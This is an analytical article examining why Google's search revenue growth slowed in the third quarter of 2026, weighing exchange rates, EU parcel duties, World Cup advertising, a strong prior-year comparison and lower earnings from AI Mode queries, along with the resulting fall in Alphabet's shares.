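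In July Pichai described AI Mode as bringing additional queries. In October, according to Forrester, Schindler said that AI Mode's fast growth had affected revenue "because of the lower monetization we were seeing" there. If every AI Mode query were additional, low earnings on those queries could not have slowed revenue. The executives' statements can both be true if some AI Mode queries are new and others replace searches that earn more. Pichai's claim was about the total number of queries, which can rise even while some ordinary searches disappear.

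The more natural reading of Schindler's words is that AI Mode replaced some searches that earned more. He was explaining why revenue growth had slowed from the second quarter, and it would be odd to list a source of extra revenue, however small, among the causes. But he may have meant only that AI Mode queries brought in less than the same number of ordinary queries would have, so that fast query growth produced a disappointing amount of revenue. That would be true even if AI Mode had replaced no other searches.

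The shift toward AI Mode is probably too small to explain the whole change in revenue per query. If AI Mode queries earn half as much as ordinary ones, each percentage point of query share that AI Mode gains lowers average revenue per query by about 0.5%. To lower the average by 4.1% in one quarter, AI Mode would have to gain about eight points, which is more than its total share in Similarweb's October estimate. Even if AI Mode queries earned nothing, it would have to gain about four points. A gain of two or three points is more plausible, and would lower the average by 1% to 1.5% if AI Mode queries earn half as much as ordinary ones.

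AI Mode's effect on revenue also had to grow between the second and third quarters to slow revenue growth. If AI Mode had reduced search revenue by 2% in both quarters, and not at all a year earlier, it would have lowered growth by about two points in each quarter without causing the slowdown. To explain even one of the five points, the loss had to increase by about $0.6 billion between the two quarters.

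## Why did search revenue growth slow?

Google's executives gave five reasons on the October call. According to Forrester, Schindler listed four: exchange rates, which he called the largest factor; lower spending by some retailers in Asia-Pacific; the end of extra advertising around the World Cup; and fast growth in AI Mode queries, which earn less. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added that the comparison was with a strong third quarter in 2025.

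The executives did not say how much each cause contributed. Based on published numbers, the strong quarter a year earlier seems to account for about two of the five percentage points of lost growth, exchange rates for one or two, and AI Mode probably for no more than two. These estimates overlap, so adding them would count part of the slowdown twice.

### What each cause does to growth

Google bills many advertisers in their own currency but reports revenue in dollars. A German shop that spends €1,000 on ads adds $1,200 to Google's revenue when a euro is worth $1.20 and $1,100 when it is worth $1.10. Reported growth therefore rises when the dollar weakens and falls when it strengthens. Growth also slows when the dollar stops weakening, because the boost from exchange rates disappears.

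The retailers cut their spending after the European Union ended a customs duty exemption for low-value parcels. Companies that ship cheap goods straight from Asia to European customers depended on the exemption. When they owe duty, they make less on each sale and can't afford to pay as much for a click. Google loses that spending, and also the competition that kept other shops' bids up. If these retailers had mostly bought cheap clicks, their cuts would also help explain why growth in clicks slowed while the average price per click rose.

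*Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026) reported that in July Google still named retail as a source of growth. An earlier case also makes the parcel rule look less important. The US ended its own exemption for parcels from China in May 2025, and search growth still rose from 12% that quarter to 15% the next.

Media and entertainment companies spent more than usual in the second quarter because of the World Cup. This could explain unusually high growth in that quarter (17%), but not unusually low growth in the third (12%). The timing also weakens Google's explanation a little, because the tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July and almost half of it fell in the third quarter. The explanation works if companies spent most of the money before the tournament or early in it, as a streaming service looking for new subscribers might.

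AI Mode reduces revenue when people use it for searches that would otherwise have earned more.

### The strong third quarter of 2025

A growth rate depends as much on last year's revenue as on this year's. Revenue growth at Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube and subscriptions, rose from 12% in the second quarter of 2025 (Alphabet, 2025) to 14% in the third (Alphabet, 2025). Search revenue alone rose 4.4% between those two quarters, more than usual.

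If search revenue had risen by 2.5% between the same quarters of 2026, about the average for 2023 and 2024, it would have reached about $64.9 billion, and yearly growth would have been 14.6%. So growth would have slowed by about two points even with a normal third quarter. The rest of the slowdown, a little under three points, comes from revenue staying flat when it would usually have risen, a shortfall of about $1.5 billion.

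Analysts had expected almost exactly that much revenue, so they seem to have made a similar calculation. But the estimate of a normal rise is based on only two years, and in 2022 search revenue fell between these quarters.

Growth over two years supports the same conclusion. Search revenue was 28% higher than in the third quarter of 2024, compared with a two-year increase of about 31% in the second quarter. Two-year growth therefore slowed too, but by only about half as much as one-year growth.

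Ashkenazi said that the comparisons would stay difficult for a few quarters. They will get harder in the next two, because search revenue grew 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet (2026), and 19% in the first quarter of 2026.

### How much was currency?

Alphabet reports its total revenue growth in constant currency, meaning as if exchange rates had not moved. Revenue grew 22% in the first quarter of 2026, or 19% in constant currency, so exchange rates added about three points (Alphabet, 2026). It grew 24% in the second quarter, or 23% in constant currency (Alphabet, 2026), and 25% on both measures in the third.

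The last column of the table shows estimated search revenue growth without currency effects, assuming exchange rates affected search as much as they affected the whole company.

| Quarter | Company growth | Company growth in constant currency | Search growth | Search growth without the currency effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 16% | 15% | 15% | 14% |
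| Q4 2025 | 18% | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Q1 2026 | 22% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| Q2 2026 | 24% | 23% | 17% | 16% |
| Q3 2026 | 25% | 25% | 12% | 12% |

The last column shows search revenue growing at a steady 16% or so for three quarters and then slowing sharply. Rounding could move any figure in that column by about a percentage point, which is too little to explain the sharp slowdown. Exchange rates could explain all of the small slowdown in the second quarter, which Southern described as the first after four quarters of acceleration. They explain only about one of the five percentage points of growth lost in the third quarter.

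Forrester makes a similar comparison and estimates that currency accounts for one to two points of the slowdown. Ashkenazi had called currency a slight headwind to yearly growth, so Forrester counts the loss of the second quarter's boost plus a small negative effect in the third. The unrounded revenue figures are consistent with a total of 0.7 to 2.6 points, which fits his estimate fairly well.

Ashkenazi also said that exchange rates had a larger effect on the comparison with the previous quarter. Alphabet's revenue grew 6% from the second quarter, or 7% in constant currency. With the same one-point adjustment, search revenue would have grown about 1% instead of staying flat, which is still less than in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

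The weak spot in Forrester's estimate, as he acknowledges, is that it lacks a constant-currency figure for search. Search may well be more exposed to exchange rates than the company as a whole, partly because of hedging. Alphabet buys contracts that pay out when the dollar rises, and it includes the gains and losses in total revenue but not in search revenue. The figures in 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, imply a hedging gain of about $0.2 billion in the third quarter and a loss of the same size a year earlier. Hedging therefore added about 0.4 points to the company's growth and nothing to the growth of search.

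Search may also earn a larger share of its revenue abroad than Alphabet as a whole. About half of Alphabet's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from outside the US, according to figures on opencapital.sh, a financial data site. If the share for search were two-thirds, Forrester's estimate of one to two points for the effect of exchange rates would rise to 1.3 to 2.6. For exchange rates to explain all five points, search would have to be at least two and a half times as exposed to them as the company. More than 100% of search revenue would then have to come from abroad, unless the currencies in which search earns the most fell furthest.

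Exchange rates can have effects that large. In the third quarter of 2022, Alphabet (2022) reported revenue growth of 6%, or 11% in constant currency. Unlike in 2026, however, the currency effect was clear in the company's total revenue.

Schindler's statement is probably true, because one or two points could easily be more than any other single cause on his list contributed. The other causes together still account for most of the slowdown.

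### Did other advertising businesses slow down too?

YouTube ad growth slowed almost as much as search growth. Huamani reported that it fell from 13% in the second quarter to 9% in the third, a drop of four points, compared with five for search. AI Mode is unlikely to have slowed YouTube ad growth, so it was probably not the main reason search growth slowed.

This is the best evidence that much of the slowdown had causes outside search. Exchange rates affect both businesses, and the retailers and the World Cup advertisers may have bought ads on both. However, the one-point difference between the two drops is not a reliable measure of AI Mode's effect. The World Cup probably mattered more to YouTube, where film studios and streaming services can show video ads. YouTube's growth also varies a good deal for reasons unrelated to search. It was 9% in the last quarter of 2025 too, when search grew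 17%.

Apple, which sells ads in its App Store and, more recently, in Maps, is a weak comparison for Google. *Apple's ad business sets all-time record as Services gains 10% to $31.6bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ad business set a record in the same quarter, but Apple doesn't disclose its size, and a record is possible with either fast or slow growth.

Growth in Apple's services revenue, which includes the ads, slowed to 10%, from 15% a year earlier, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). But Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, pointed to weak mobile gaming and to changes in how the App Store does business in some countries, neither of which has much to do with search ads.

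Apple's results also depend on Google's. The Information's *How Apple Got Caught Up in Google Search Ads Slowdown* attributes part of Apple's slowdown to the shift in search. Google pays Apple 36% of the revenue from search ads in Safari, Apple's browser, or about $20 billion a year, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌AI搜索变现受阻 苹果服务业务收入增长也随之放缓* (2026). The same article reports that Apple's services growth slowed from 12% to 10%. The payments are about a sixth of Apple's services revenue, so if their growth fell by five percentage points, as search revenue growth did, Apple's services growth would fall by about 0.8 points. To that extent, Apple's slowdown results from Google's and isn't independent evidence of a weak advertising market.

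One forecast from Apple supports Schindler's explanation, but it looks too high. In July, Parekh expected exchange rates to take about five points off services growth in the July to September quarter, according to *애플 서비스 '역대 최대'에도 성장세 둔화…게임 부진·환율 영향* (박, 2026), a Korean report on Apple's results. An effect that large on Google's search revenue could explain the whole slowdown. However, the forecast would mean that Apple's services grew by about 15% before currency effects, in a quarter when the App Store hardly grew. It is also hard to reconcile with the slight headwind that Ashkenazi described for the same three months.

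Meta and Amazon would make a better comparison than Apple, because they sell ads to many of the same retailers and don't share in Google's search revenue. A similar slowdown at both companies would point to currency, trade or the advertising market, while steady growth would make AI Mode a more likely explanation.

### How large could the effect of AI Mode be?

Forrester points out that exchange rates could be the largest single cause of the slowdown and still explain only a small part of it. He estimates that they explain at most two points. If that is right, and exchange rates are the largest of the four causes Schindler listed, then AI Mode also explains at most two points. Two points of growth are worth about $1.1 billion in the quarter.

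This is an upper limit, and the true effect could be far smaller. The limit would rise to about two and a half points if search is as exposed to currency as the two-thirds example assumes. It also depends on Schindler's ranking of the causes, and he had a reason to prefer one that Google doesn't control. But he was speaking to investors and had the figures for each cause, so an outright false ranking would have been risky.

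The $1.5 billion shortfall against a normal third quarter leads to a similar conclusion. A one-point effect from exchange rates would explain about $0.6 billion of it. The retailers, the World Cup and AI Mode would together account for the remaining $0.9 billion. AI Mode could have reduced revenue by more than $0.9 billion only if the rest of search was doing better than in a normal year, which is possible because queries were growing unusually fast.

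Schindler named AI Mode as a cause of the slowdown, though some investors think it did not matter at all. Librarian Capital (2026), in *Alphabet*, an investment newsletter, argues that AI searches earn money and that other factors slowed revenue growth in the third quarter. But AI searches can earn money and still earn less than the searches they replace.

### Which causes will last?

Forrester argues that every cause except AI Mode will fade. Exchange-rate movements reverse or companies get used to them, the World Cup is over, retailers adjust their budgets to the new duty within a few quarters, and a difficult comparison goes away by itself. AI Mode is different, he says, because Google is promoting it and the added queries also earn less.

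The argument is right that AI Mode reduces search revenue, but lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean slower growth. AI Mode slows growth only while the loss it causes is increasing as a share of revenue. For example, if search revenue would grow 15% a year without AI Mode, and AI Mode reduces it by 1% in the first year, 3% in the second and 4% in the third and fourth, revenue would grow about 13% in the second year, 14% in the third and 15% in the fourth.

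| Year | Revenue lost to AI Mode | Growth in search revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 3% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 4% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 4% | 15.0% |

Growth is slowest in the second year, when the loss increases most, and returns to normal in the fourth, when the loss is still at its largest. Google's revenue would remain permanently lower than it would have been without AI Mode, but its growth rate would no longer show this. Whether the loss keeps growing depends on how many more searches move to AI Mode and whether Google can earn more from them.

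The parcel duty may also reduce Google's revenue permanently. The EU has ended the exemption rather than suspended it, and if shipping cheap parcels to Europe is no longer profitable, some retailers will never return to their old advertising budgets. Their cuts would stop lowering the growth rate after four quarters, once the comparison is with a period in which they had already made them, but Google would still be without the revenue.

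Exchange rates could slow growth for longer than Forrester's timeline suggests. They lowered revenue between the second and third quarters, so the dollar must have strengthened against the other currencies in which Google earns revenue. If rates stay where they are, they will still reduce year-over-year growth in the second quarter of 2027, because the dollar was weaker in the second quarter of 2026.

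A general weakness in advertising could last even longer. Google did not name it as a cause, but the slowdown at YouTube is consistent with it. Companies often cut advertising when they expect their own sales to slow, and there is no set date for them to start spending again.

Fourth-quarter results will partly test Forrester's view. The World Cup will no longer affect the quarterly comparison, while AI Mode will probably have kept growing. Search revenue grew 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, a high rate to match, so a further slowdown in yearly growth would not by itself prove Forrester right. The rise in revenue from the third quarter to the fourth will be more informative. It was between 11% and 12% in 2025, and a much smaller rise in 2026, without a large movement in exchange rates, would make AI Mode a more likely cause of the slowdown.

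## Why does a query in AI Mode earn less than an ordinary one?

Google has confirmed that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, but not how much less or why. The most likely reason is that Google shows fewer ads there. It was still testing ads in AI Mode when it launched the product around the world, and a year later those ads had not reached every country. People may also click on fewer ads after reading an answer, or ask questions that are worth less to advertisers, but there is less evidence for these explanations.

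### What Google had said before

In October 2025 Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked Schindler how AI answers affected clicks per query, the price of clicks and conversion rates (the share of clicks that lead to a sale). Schindler gave no separate figure for AI answers on any of these, but said that AI Overviews earned money at "approximately the same rate", even with the number of ads Google then placed around and inside them, according to Alphabet's transcript. He had said so on earlier calls too, and AdExchanger, an advertising technology trade publication, called the reply "mantra-like".

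He made no such claim for AI Mode, where he said on the same call that Google was testing ads and that it was "really too early to tell" how they were doing. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, he said Google was in the early stages of experimenting with ways to earn money from AI Mode, such as placing ads below the answer. By April, Google was also testing a format that shows which shops sell the products an answer recommends, Schindler said in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

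His statement in October 2026 was about AI Mode, so it did not contradict what he had said about AI Overviews. The headline of Southern (2026), *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, was also about AI Mode.

The claim about AI Overviews is still hard to check because Schindler did not say what he was comparing. He probably meant that Google showed some people a summary and others none for the same kinds of query, and that both groups brought in about the same revenue. He also said "approximately", and even a small percentage difference could be a lot of money. If pages with AI Overviews bring in half of search revenue and earn 4% less than they otherwise would, Google loses about $1.3 billion a quarter. That is more than the roughly $1.1 billion of the slowdown that AI Mode could account for under Forrester's estimate.

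The same-rate claim may also have been easier to satisfy in 2025, when AI Overviews appeared on fewer commercial queries, because a summary can't reduce ad revenue on a page that had no ads. By July 2026 the summaries were spreading to more commercial queries, and Schindler called monetization on queries with AI Overviews "encouraging", according to PPC Land. "Encouraging" is vaguer than "the same", though he may have meant the same thing.

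AdExchanger also wrote that AI Overviews and AI Mode had "yet to generate significant revenue". For AI Overviews, this and Schindler's claim can both be true if the ads above and below the summary earn as much as before and the ads inside it earn very little.

AI Overviews could also reduce revenue indirectly, by sending people into AI Mode. In February Pichai said Google had made the step from one to the other "completely seamless", and Goodwin's October article attributes the growth in AI Mode to AI Overviews. If someone reads a summary, asks a follow-up question and never returns to the results page, Google could attribute the lost ad click to either product, depending on how it keeps its records.

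### How large is the gap?

A picture caption in Abu-Fadel's article describes AI Mode's earnings as "well below" those of traditional search, but neither the article nor Google has given a figure.

Revenue alone isn't enough to work out how much less a query in AI Mode earns either, because the answer also depends on how many AI Mode queries replace other searches. Suppose Google handles 200 ordinary queries, then people start using AI Mode for six queries and search revenue falls by 1%. If all six replaced ordinary queries, a query in AI Mode earns a third less than an ordinary one. If only three did, the other three added some revenue, so a query in AI Mode must earn five-sixths less to produce the same loss.

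### Possible reasons

Revenue per query depends on the share of queries that show ads, the number of paid clicks per query with ads, and the cost per click. Each possible reason that an AI Mode query earns less mainly involves one of these factors.

| Possible reason | What it mainly lowers | What Google has said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Mode has no ads in some countries | Ad coverage | Confirmed that ads were still reaching new markets in October 2026 |
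| Long questions are hard to match with ads | Ad coverage | Confirmed as a past difficulty, which it says AI has reduced |
| Google is holding ads back | Ad coverage | Confirmed that it tested before expanding, but not why |
| One purchase takes several prompts | Ad coverage | Confirmed that follow-up questions are common, but not their effect on revenue |
| Fewer ads fit around an answer | Paid clicks per query with ads | Not confirmed |
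| The answer makes a click unnecessary | Paid clicks per query with ads | Not confirmed |
| People ask at an earlier stage of a purchase | Cost-per-click | Not confirmed |

### Fewer queries with ads

AI Mode spread much faster than its ads, and where it has no ads, even a search for car insurance earns nothing. Google had launched AI Mode in 40 languages by October 2025, when it was still testing ads in AI Mode. A year later, the ads were about to reach ten more markets (Rijo, 2026, *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*).

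The lack of ads in AI Mode in some countries could alone produce a large gap. Suppose 40% of AI Mode queries come from those countries, and the rest earn 80% as much as ordinary queries. On average, a query in AI Mode would then earn 48% as much as an ordinary one (0.6 × 0.8), and most of the gap would come from the countries without ads. The effect would be smaller if ordinary searches in those countries earned little.

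Long questions cause a different problem because they are harder to match with advertisers' bids. Many shops will have bid on something close to "running shoes flat feet", but few will have bid on anything like a 25-word question about flat feet, a sore knee, a wide fitting and a limit of $100. Google has to work out which bids fit, and if it isn't confident it may show no ad. Schindler said in both February and April that longer and more complex searches used to be hard to earn money from, and that Gemini, Google's family of AI models, had greatly improved the company's ability to place ads on them. He did not say that they now earn as much as short ones.

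Anmuth asked in April whether Google could show ads on more than the 20% of queries where it had historically shown them. Schindler answered that "there is upside in that coverage number". The 20% figure is consistent with the Google document from 2020 that put the share of queries without ads at about 80%. It covers all of search, and Google has published no equivalent for AI Mode. In October 2025 Ross Sandler of Barclays used the same 20% for the share of queries that are commercial. That is a slightly different measure, because Google may have no suitable ad for someone who is about to buy.

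Higher coverage doesn't always mean more revenue, however. Schindler said in February that Gemini had helped Google show far fewer irrelevant ads. Removing an ad that nobody would have clicked lowers coverage but costs Google almost no revenue.

AI Mode may also attract questions that never earned much. Suppose Google shows ads on 20% of ordinary queries and earns 25 cents from each query with ads, an average of 5 cents per query. If it shows ads on 10% of AI Mode queries because fewer of them are commercial, and still earns 25 cents from each query with ads, the average is 2.5 cents. The average AI Mode query would then earn half as much as an ordinary one, even though each question earns what it would have earned on a results page.

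This probably explains part of the gap, because AI Mode encourages long, exploratory questions that few people used to type into a search box. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Schindler named AI Mode as a cause of slower revenue growth, and growth would not slow if people had merely moved their unprofitable questions to AI Mode.

### Fewer ads around the answer

An ordinary results page has room for several ads. Say that three shops advertise to the runner with flat feet:

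| Ad | Chance of a click | Price per click | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4% | $2.00 | 8 cents |
| Second | 2% | $1.50 | 3 cents |
| Third | 1% | $1.00 | 1 cent |

The ordinary results page earns 12 cents per query on average. If AI Mode shows only the first ad, and puts it below a long answer where 3% of people click on it instead of 4%, the query earns 6 cents. That is half as much, even though the query is just as commercial and the price per click is the same.

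In the simplest kind of auction, the remaining place doesn't automatically become more expensive when shops compete for one place instead of three. The runner-up's bid sets the price, and that bid hasn't changed. The price rises only if the shops that lost their places start bidding more.

Rijo writes that AI Mode "squeezed search ad slots" in the third quarter, but this does not show that Google itself gave a lack of space as the reason. Google has confirmed that it tested ads below the answer, where many people will never scroll.

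AI Overviews are the closest thing to a test of whether ad space matters. Like AI Mode, they answer the question at the top of the screen, but they keep the results page and its ads. If pages with an Overview really earn about as much as pages without one, an AI answer does not have to reduce ad revenue, and the loss of the surrounding ads better explains AI Mode's lower earnings.

I find this the most persuasive argument that fewer ads matter more than fewer clicks, but it isn't conclusive. It relies on Google's own claim about AI Overviews. AI Mode gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions, so it may tell people more of what they want to know than the short summary in an AI Overview.

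### Clicks that the answer makes unnecessary

Much of the debate about AI answers concerns clicks on unpaid links. These clicks matter a great deal to website owners, but Google earns nothing from them, so a publisher can lose half its visitors from search without Google losing any search revenue. AdExchanger similarly wrote that investors could set aside their worry about Google's revenue while publishers were still suffering.

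Google's own figure for clicks is too vague to help much. In July Pichai said that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Google handles about 96 billion searches a week, based on 5 trillion a year, so if "billions" meant five billion, there would be one such click for every 19 searches. But only some searches include an AI answer, and Pichai did not say how many, or whether he was counting clicks on ads. Nick Fox had made the same claim a few days earlier, and PPC Land notes that data on click-through rates, the share of people shown a link who click on it, suggested otherwise.

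An answer reduces revenue only if it prevents a click on an ad. A search for the date of a battle has no ads, so answering it loses no revenue. A runner who wants to buy shoes still has to pay for them somewhere, so an answer can't fully replace her visit to a shop. The clicks most at risk are the ones people make while comparing products. The runner might once have clicked on the ads of three shops to see what each recommended. If AI Mode makes the comparison for her, she may click only on the shop she has chosen.

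Google would not necessarily earn less from her. Suppose a shop makes $45 on a pair of shoes, and one in ten such runners buys a pair. If each runner clicks on three ads, each click has a one in 30 chance of leading to a sale, so it is worth $1.50 to a shop, and the three together are worth $4.50. If each runner clicks only once, after reading an answer, that click has a one in ten chance of leading to a sale and is worth $4.50. Competition between shops could in time push up the price of that click until Google earned as much as before.

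This takes time and depends on advertisers noticing that the clicks have become more valuable. Kerhoas found AI search activity to be nearly invisible in Google's reports to advertisers, which makes it hard for a shop to tell that clicks from AI Mode are worth a higher bid. Google's automated bidding could make up for that, since it may detect the difference even when the shop can't.

In February Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo suggested to Google that people were getting more of the benefit of AI search on Google's own pages and less from links to other sites, and asked how revenue could keep up. Schindler replied with a list of improvements to search ads. In April Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether AI tools were shortening the path to a purchase and making each click more likely to lead to a sale. Schindler talked about the growth of search in general. Neither answer confirms or rules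 out a loss of clicks.

Wang and colleagues found that search sessions fell, which offers some indirect support for the idea that answers settle questions sooner. But sessions may also have fallen because people disliked AI Mode and looked elsewhere, and the fall does not measure how many ad clicks Google lost.

### Earlier questions and longer conversations

A click is worth less to an advertiser when the person is further from buying. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) describes AI Mode as moving queries to an earlier stage of the purchase. Marketers call the path from first interest to sale a funnel because fewer people remain at each stage. Someone who asks whether flat feet cause knee pain may eventually buy shoes. If one click in 150 at this stage leads to a sale, each click is worth 30 cents to a shop that makes $45 a pair, compared with $1.50 for a click from a runner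 who is already comparing models.

Jarboe, who writes for people who manage advertising budgets, is inferring this; Google hasn't reported it. The inference is consistent with AI Mode queries being longer, though someone who knows exactly what she wants can also ask a long question. In October 2025 Schindler said Google could eventually show more attractive ads on queries that "are not fully commercial but could have an adjacent commercial relationship".

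Earlier questions should make the average click cheaper, but an answer that compares options for people should make it more valuable. Both effects can occur in one conversation, where several early prompts are worth little and the final one is worth a lot. The average price across all of Google's ads would then hide both effects.

Longer conversations also reduce revenue per query without reducing total revenue, as in the example of five prompts and one ad click. Google has confirmed that conversations are getting longer. In February Pichai said that daily AI Mode queries per user in the US had doubled since launch and that a significant portion of queries led to a follow-up question. If Schindler was comparing revenue per query, some of the "lower monetization" he described comes from spreading the revenue from the same purchase over more queries.

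### What Alphabet's click figures can show

If AI Mode strongly discouraged clicks on ads, growth in paid clicks should have slowed as AI Mode spread. Alphabet's figures don't show a steady decline in that growth. The percentages for the third quarter of 2025 come from Schindler's remarks on the October 2025 call, and the percentages for the third quarter of 2026 come from the filing that Rijo reports.

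| Period | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +7% | +7% |
| First half of 2026 | +13% | +4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% |

AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter in the year to May 2026, yet growth in paid clicks rose from 7% to 13%. Any clicks lost to AI Mode in that period must have been outnumbered by clicks gained from other sources. Growth in paid clicks then fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026, when Google first blamed AI Mode. AI Mode could by then have become large enough to have a noticeable effect, but the retailers' cuts and the end of World Cup advertising came in the same quarter.

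The apparent cause of the slowdown also depends on which quarters are compared. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue growth slowed because growth in clicks slowed. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, revenue growth slowed from 15% to 12% even though clicks grew slightly faster, because growth in prices fell from 7% to 4%. The first comparison is consistent with AI Mode removing clicks, and the second with AI Mode making them cheaper. Neither can show which effect is real, because Alphabet does not separate clicks in AI Mode from other clicks.

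### Is Google holding ads back?

Google could also be earning less from AI Mode by choice. If Google wants people to get into the habit of using it, it has reason to show few ads at first, because ads may annoy users who can easily switch to another AI assistant. Schindler's statements are consistent with this. In October 2025 he said Google would "continue to test and learn" before expanding ads in AI Mode. Asked in April about ads in the Gemini app, he said Google was "not rushing anything" and that formats that work in AI Mode would probably work there too.

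These remarks confirm that Google was cautious, but not that it was giving up revenue to build a habit among users. Google may not have had good ads to show, because it was designing new formats for conversations and an ad that suits a list of links can look out of place in the middle of an answer. A shortage of suitable formats or a deliberate limit on ads would leave AI Mode with low ad coverage, and Google can change either more easily than it can change how people behave after reading an answer.

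## How much of the fall in Alphabet's shares was about search?

Slower search growth was probably one of the main reasons Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, the day after the results. Nobody can say how much of the fall it caused, because investors learned about it, a second quarter of negative cash flow and disappointing earnings within a few hours. The best evidence that search mattered is from July, when Alphabet also reported heavy spending and negative cash flow but search was growing faster, and the shares only dipped.

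### The size of the fall

Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). A 12.64% fall implies a price of about $324.90 the day before, so each share lost about $41. Rijo (2026) notes in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that it was the shares' worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Most of the drop came on Wednesday evening, when the shares traded at $289.95 after hours, according to Huamani.

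The wider market did not cause the fall in Alphabet's shares. Four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose that Thursday, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The index fell 0.3%, but would have risen without Alphabet.

Press estimates of the loss in market value range from $480 billion to $511 billion, mainly because they use prices from different times of day. The highest is Bloomberg's, reported in EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026).

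| Time on 29 October (New York) | Share price | Estimated loss in market value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:35 a.m. (Bloomberg) | $281.37 | $511 billion |
| 1:30 p.m. (Forbes) | – | $480 billion |
| Close (Rijo) | $283.82 | $482 billion |

The first and last rows are consistent. The shares were down about $43.50 at 9:35 and about $41.06 at the close, and $511 billion × 41.06 ÷ 43.50 is about $482 billion.

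Even the closing figure is approximate, because it depends on which shares one counts. Alphabet's net income and earnings per share imply about 12.3 billion shares, including some that it has promised but not yet issued. A loss of $41.06 per share would total about $507 billion, so headlines that rounded it to $500 billion were close enough.

The one-day loss was Alphabet's largest, which is presumably the record Jadeja (2026) refers to in *Alphabet Lost a Record $500 Billion in a Day*. The chipmaker Nvidia lost more, $593 billion, on 27 January 2025. Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026) ranks Alphabet's loss second, though it mistakenly gives the amount as half a billion dollars.

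### The other bad news

Alphabet's operations generated $42.29 billion of cash in the third quarter, but it spent $51.36 billion on property and equipment, including data centers, more than double the figure a year earlier. The difference, called free cash flow, was minus $9.07 billion, compared with minus $5.86 billion in the second quarter. Analysts had expected a better figure, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a Chinese report on the results.

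Free cash flow could fall much further in the fourth quarter. Alphabet kept its plan for $195 billion to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If operations bring in as much cash as in the third quarter, free cash flow will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion. Ashkenazi told investors to expect a significant increase in capital spending in 2027. Alphabet's commitments to future purchases, leases and investments came to about $1.08 trillion at the end of September.

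A company in this position has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. Borrowing had become expensive. Earlier in October, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached its highest level since 2002.

Earnings per share were $2.12, against forecasts of about $3.01. An $8.7 billion loss on shares that Alphabet owns in other companies accounted for 55 cents of the difference. Alphabet attributed the loss to its stake in the rocket company SpaceX, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). It was a paper loss, meaning the stake fell in value but Alphabet paid nothing out. A year earlier Alphabet had recorded a $10.7 billion gain on its shareholdings, so net income fell even though operating profit rose 30%, as Xinhua reported.

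Without that loss, earnings would have been about $2.67 per share, still 34 cents below forecasts. The shortfall in search revenue, about $1.6 billion, reduced earnings by at most 13 cents per share before tax, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Some analysts may have included investment gains in their forecasts, in which case the underlying business fell short by less than 34 cents.

YouTube ads lost four points of growth, worth about $0.4 billion a quarter, compared with five points, worth $2.8 billion, for search. Although the YouTube slowdown was smaller in dollars, it gave investors a reason to worry about advertising in general as well as search.

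Cloud revenue grew 103%, after growing 82% in the second quarter. It reached $30.71 billion, above analysts' forecasts of $28.8 billion according to MarketWatch, or $29.57 billion according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, wrote that institutional investors had been looking for Cloud growth of more than 115%. That would have meant Cloud revenue of about $32.5 billion, or $1.8 billion more than Alphabet reported. This shortfall was slightly larger than the amount by which search revenue missed analysts' forecasts.

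### What analysts blamed

On the evening of the results, Shmulik wrote that they contained far more negatives than positives. He called the drop in search growth a "material deceleration" and said it had left investors wondering why query growth was helping revenue less than before.

David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, an investment firm, was also more worried about search than about Cloud. He told the Associated Press that Cloud's results were real evidence that Alphabet could take the lead in AI from Microsoft, but added, "The problem is everything else." He thought investors feared that AI was taking business from search and needed to see search growth speed up.

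Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that Google was cannibalizing its own product because somebody else would if it didn't. He said people who rely on AI Overviews don't click on ads. Google had blamed AI Mode instead.

Schindler also told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", which would mean that fewer than half replace other searches. Those replacements could still reduce revenue a lot. For example, if six out of ten AI Mode queries are new and earn 0.5 units of revenue each, Google gains 3 units. If the other four replace car-insurance searches that earned 5 units each, and now earn 0.5, Google loses 18.

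Nick Jones of the bank BNP Paribas described a different fear about search, writing that the results had probably revived concern about rivals such as ChatGPT and Meta's Muse, an AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user. If agents do people's shopping, fewer people will see Google's ads. Queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, so users are probably not leaving Google in large numbers yet, but that growth is weak evidence of how they will shop in a few years.

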